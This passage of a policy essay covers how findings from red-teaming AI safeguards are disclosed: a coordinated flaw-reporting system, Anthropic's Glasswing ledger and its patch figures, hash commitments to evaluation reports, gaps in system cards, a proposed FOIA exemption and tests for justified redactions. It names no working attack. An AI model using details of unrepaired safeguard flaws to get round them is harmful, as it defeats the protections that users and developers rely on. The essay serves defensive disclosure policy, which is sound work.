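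In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the same group again withheld its supplementary data and referred requests to IBBIS. AI evaluators could deposit answer keys and transcripts with a similar body, perhaps using the grades that biosecurity researchers have proposed for pathogen data. They would need quicker decisions, however, because the *Science* paper took two years and the imaginary developer has a few weeks.

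### One flaw, several developers

If the red-teamer tells only the imaginary developer how the safeguards failed, other companies whose safeguards have the same fault will not learn about it. Shared faults are common, because a method that works against one model often works against similar ones.

In March 2025, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, proposed a system for passing these reports on. In a summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, two of its authors, Longpre and Appel, say that many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer, partly because they don't know what to report, when, or to whom.

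Under the proposal, a researcher would follow a checklist for testing in good faith and then fill in a standard report. The report identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names any policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's answers, the researcher should also say how often the bad answer appears, because a model that gives dangerous advice in 40 of 100 attempts needs attention sooner than one that does so once.

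Developers would offer these researchers a safe harbor, accept anonymous reports through a proper system instead of just an email address, and offer rewards for reporting safety flaws as well as security flaws.

A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and send them to everyone affected, including companies that host a model or build it into a product. Researchers need the center because many products use AI models without the public's knowledge, so a researcher working alone cannot list every company that should be told.

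The center would also hold details of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would badly want to steal. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that reporting a flaw before it is repaired is riskier when several models share it. For hazardous tests, the instructions for reproducing a flaw could be as dangerous as the answers it produces. The center could reduce the risk by first sending companies a general warning, then giving the instructions only to those that might be affected and can store them securely.

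HackerOne's safe harbor resembles part of the proposal, but it does not help a report reach other developers. In its October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI said it wanted CAISI to work with industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum on sharing technical information (Lehane). That could do some of the center's work for large companies, but an independent researcher would still need somewhere to send a report. It is unclear how many developers would accept the standard form, or who would run the center.

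### When reports outrun repairs

A report protects people only if someone acts on it. In software security, for example, reports can arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also looks for flaws in open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger.

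In November the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger and found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) listed 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic counted every flaw for which maintainers had released a repair, whether or not they had answered the report.

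Either way, most of the reported flaws had no known fix. The repaired share was about 4% by VulnCheck's count and 12% by Anthropic's. The trend in Anthropic's own figures is visible from an earlier reading of the dashboard, which Openwall (2026) preserved on its mailing list.

| Anthropic's count | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
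| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled while the backlog tripled. The comparison is approximate, because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals.

The shortage is mainly of people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. KIberblick adds that curl now takes reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports were arriving from all sources.

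Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, an openly critical company that sells data about vulnerabilities, treats a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait. The figure does not support that reading, which would be a strong argument for publishing sooner if it were true.

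Unlike software maintainers, an AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard for every user at once. It cannot do that for published weights, or for an old version that a customer still runs. Automated red-teaming could also overwhelm a developer's safety staff with reports, as it has overwhelmed software maintainers. Evaluators should therefore send the most serious findings first, with evidence that they are real. They should also be wary of publishing details on a fixed date if the developer is working on a repair and nobody is yet exploiting the flaw. Some deadline is still necessary, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never finishing the repair.

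### Proving that a hidden finding exists

Outsiders have little reason to believe claims they cannot inspect. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic's ledger is a partial answer. For each finding, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the finding's description. Changing even one letter of the description would change the hash, and nobody can realistically work out the description from the hash. Anthropic reveals the description when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the description since it made the entry.

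The imaginary developer could do the same with its full evaluation report. It would publish the hash on the day it released the model and keep the report in secure storage. A regulator or court that later obtained the report could confirm that nobody had softened the findings after something went wrong. A hash cannot show that a report is honest or that the tests were any good. It also protects a very short secret poorly, because an outsider can hash every likely answer and look for a match. A developer committing to a single score should add a long random string to it before hashing.

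### What companies leave out

The public usually learns about a developer's tests from a system card. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated their safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary. Developers can therefore largely decide what to disclose about dangerous capabilities.

Scores on public questions, such as those in the WMDP benchmark, are the easiest results to disclose, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

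Published accounts of more sensitive work differ in how clearly they indicate what they leave out. SecureBio and METR both told readers that something was missing, but Anthropic's account of its nuclear work with the NNSA gives the classifier's scores without the red-teaming results. There may be good security reasons for that, but a reader could mistake the classifier's high score for a measure of the model's overall safety.

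An accurate figure can mislead without its context. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2% for Glasswing. This rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total, but readers could mistake it for the share of all findings that are real. It also counts some real flaws that maintainers already knew about or will probably never fix. Anthropic explains all this on the same page, so a careful reader can interpret the number correctly.

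A system card could provide similar context for a biology evaluation without quoting any answers. It could state which version of the model the team tested, whether that version refused requests, how many questions there were and how often the team asked each one. It could also say who marked the answers, how specialists scored on the questions, how long the testing took and whether an outsider read the transcripts. These details would show readers if a test was hurried or weak, while giving an attacker very little help.

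### The freedom-of-information request

Some test data reaches the government, where the public may be able to request it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. In the October 2025 letter, OpenAI proposed exempting from FOIA the "sensitive technical data" that companies voluntarily share with CAISI and its partner agencies. Lehane argued that this would encourage companies to cooperate.

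The argument has some force because CAISI cannot compel developers to share anything. A company that feared its weaknesses would become public might share less, which would make the government's tests worse. Congress also set a precedent in 2015, when it exempted from public disclosure cyber threat information that companies voluntarily share with the government.

FOIA already protects much of this material because it exempts properly classified records, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the commercial exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A new exemption would require an act of Congress and would mainly give companies more certainty.

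The harm to the public depends on what counts as "sensitive technical data", which Lehane does not define. A narrow reading would cover transcripts and descriptions of unrepaired faults, while a broad one might also cover a company's warning to CAISI that its model had failed a test. A journalist then could not find out whether officials knew about a danger before the model's release. The request covers data that companies supply, so it would not obviously include CAISI's own results, but an agency could argue that those results reveal the company's data.

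Records requests matter more while CAISI publishes less, but they are already a weak tool, as Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House framework showed. Lehane also proposed that CAISI report every year on its evaluations and red-teaming. If the reports named the models and gave the results, they would be a fair exchange for a narrow exemption from records requests. General descriptions of CAISI's activities would not make up for the lost access.

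Any exemption Congress grants should list the protected material, such as answer keys, transcripts with hazardous answers and faults that a developer hasn't yet repaired. Protection for a fault should end some time after the repair. Dates, model names, overall results and any correspondence about delaying or changing a finding should remain open to requests.

### Tests for a justified redaction

Whoever approves a redaction, whether in a system card, an outside evaluator's report or a government record, should be able to answer yes to these questions:

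- Can the person asking for the cut say what a reader could do with the passage that they could not do already? If the same information is easy to find elsewhere, removing it protects nobody.
- Is the reason really safety? Anthropic's worry that METR's evidence would help other developers might be a safety concern, but it is also a commercial one, and readers should know when a cut serves both purposes.
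- Is it the smallest cut that works? An editor can usually remove a dangerous answer and leave in the fact that the model gave it.
- Can readers see where the cut is, why someone made it and whether the conclusion depends on the missing part?
- Do the people who can repair the problem have the full version? Anyone the test harmed should also have heard from the testers directly, whatever the public report leaves out.
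- Has a qualified person who does not work for the developer read the complete text, with the freedom to say publicly that the edited version is misleading?
- Is there a date for looking at the cut again? A repaired safeguard may no longer need secrecy, while a correct answer about a pathogen probably will.
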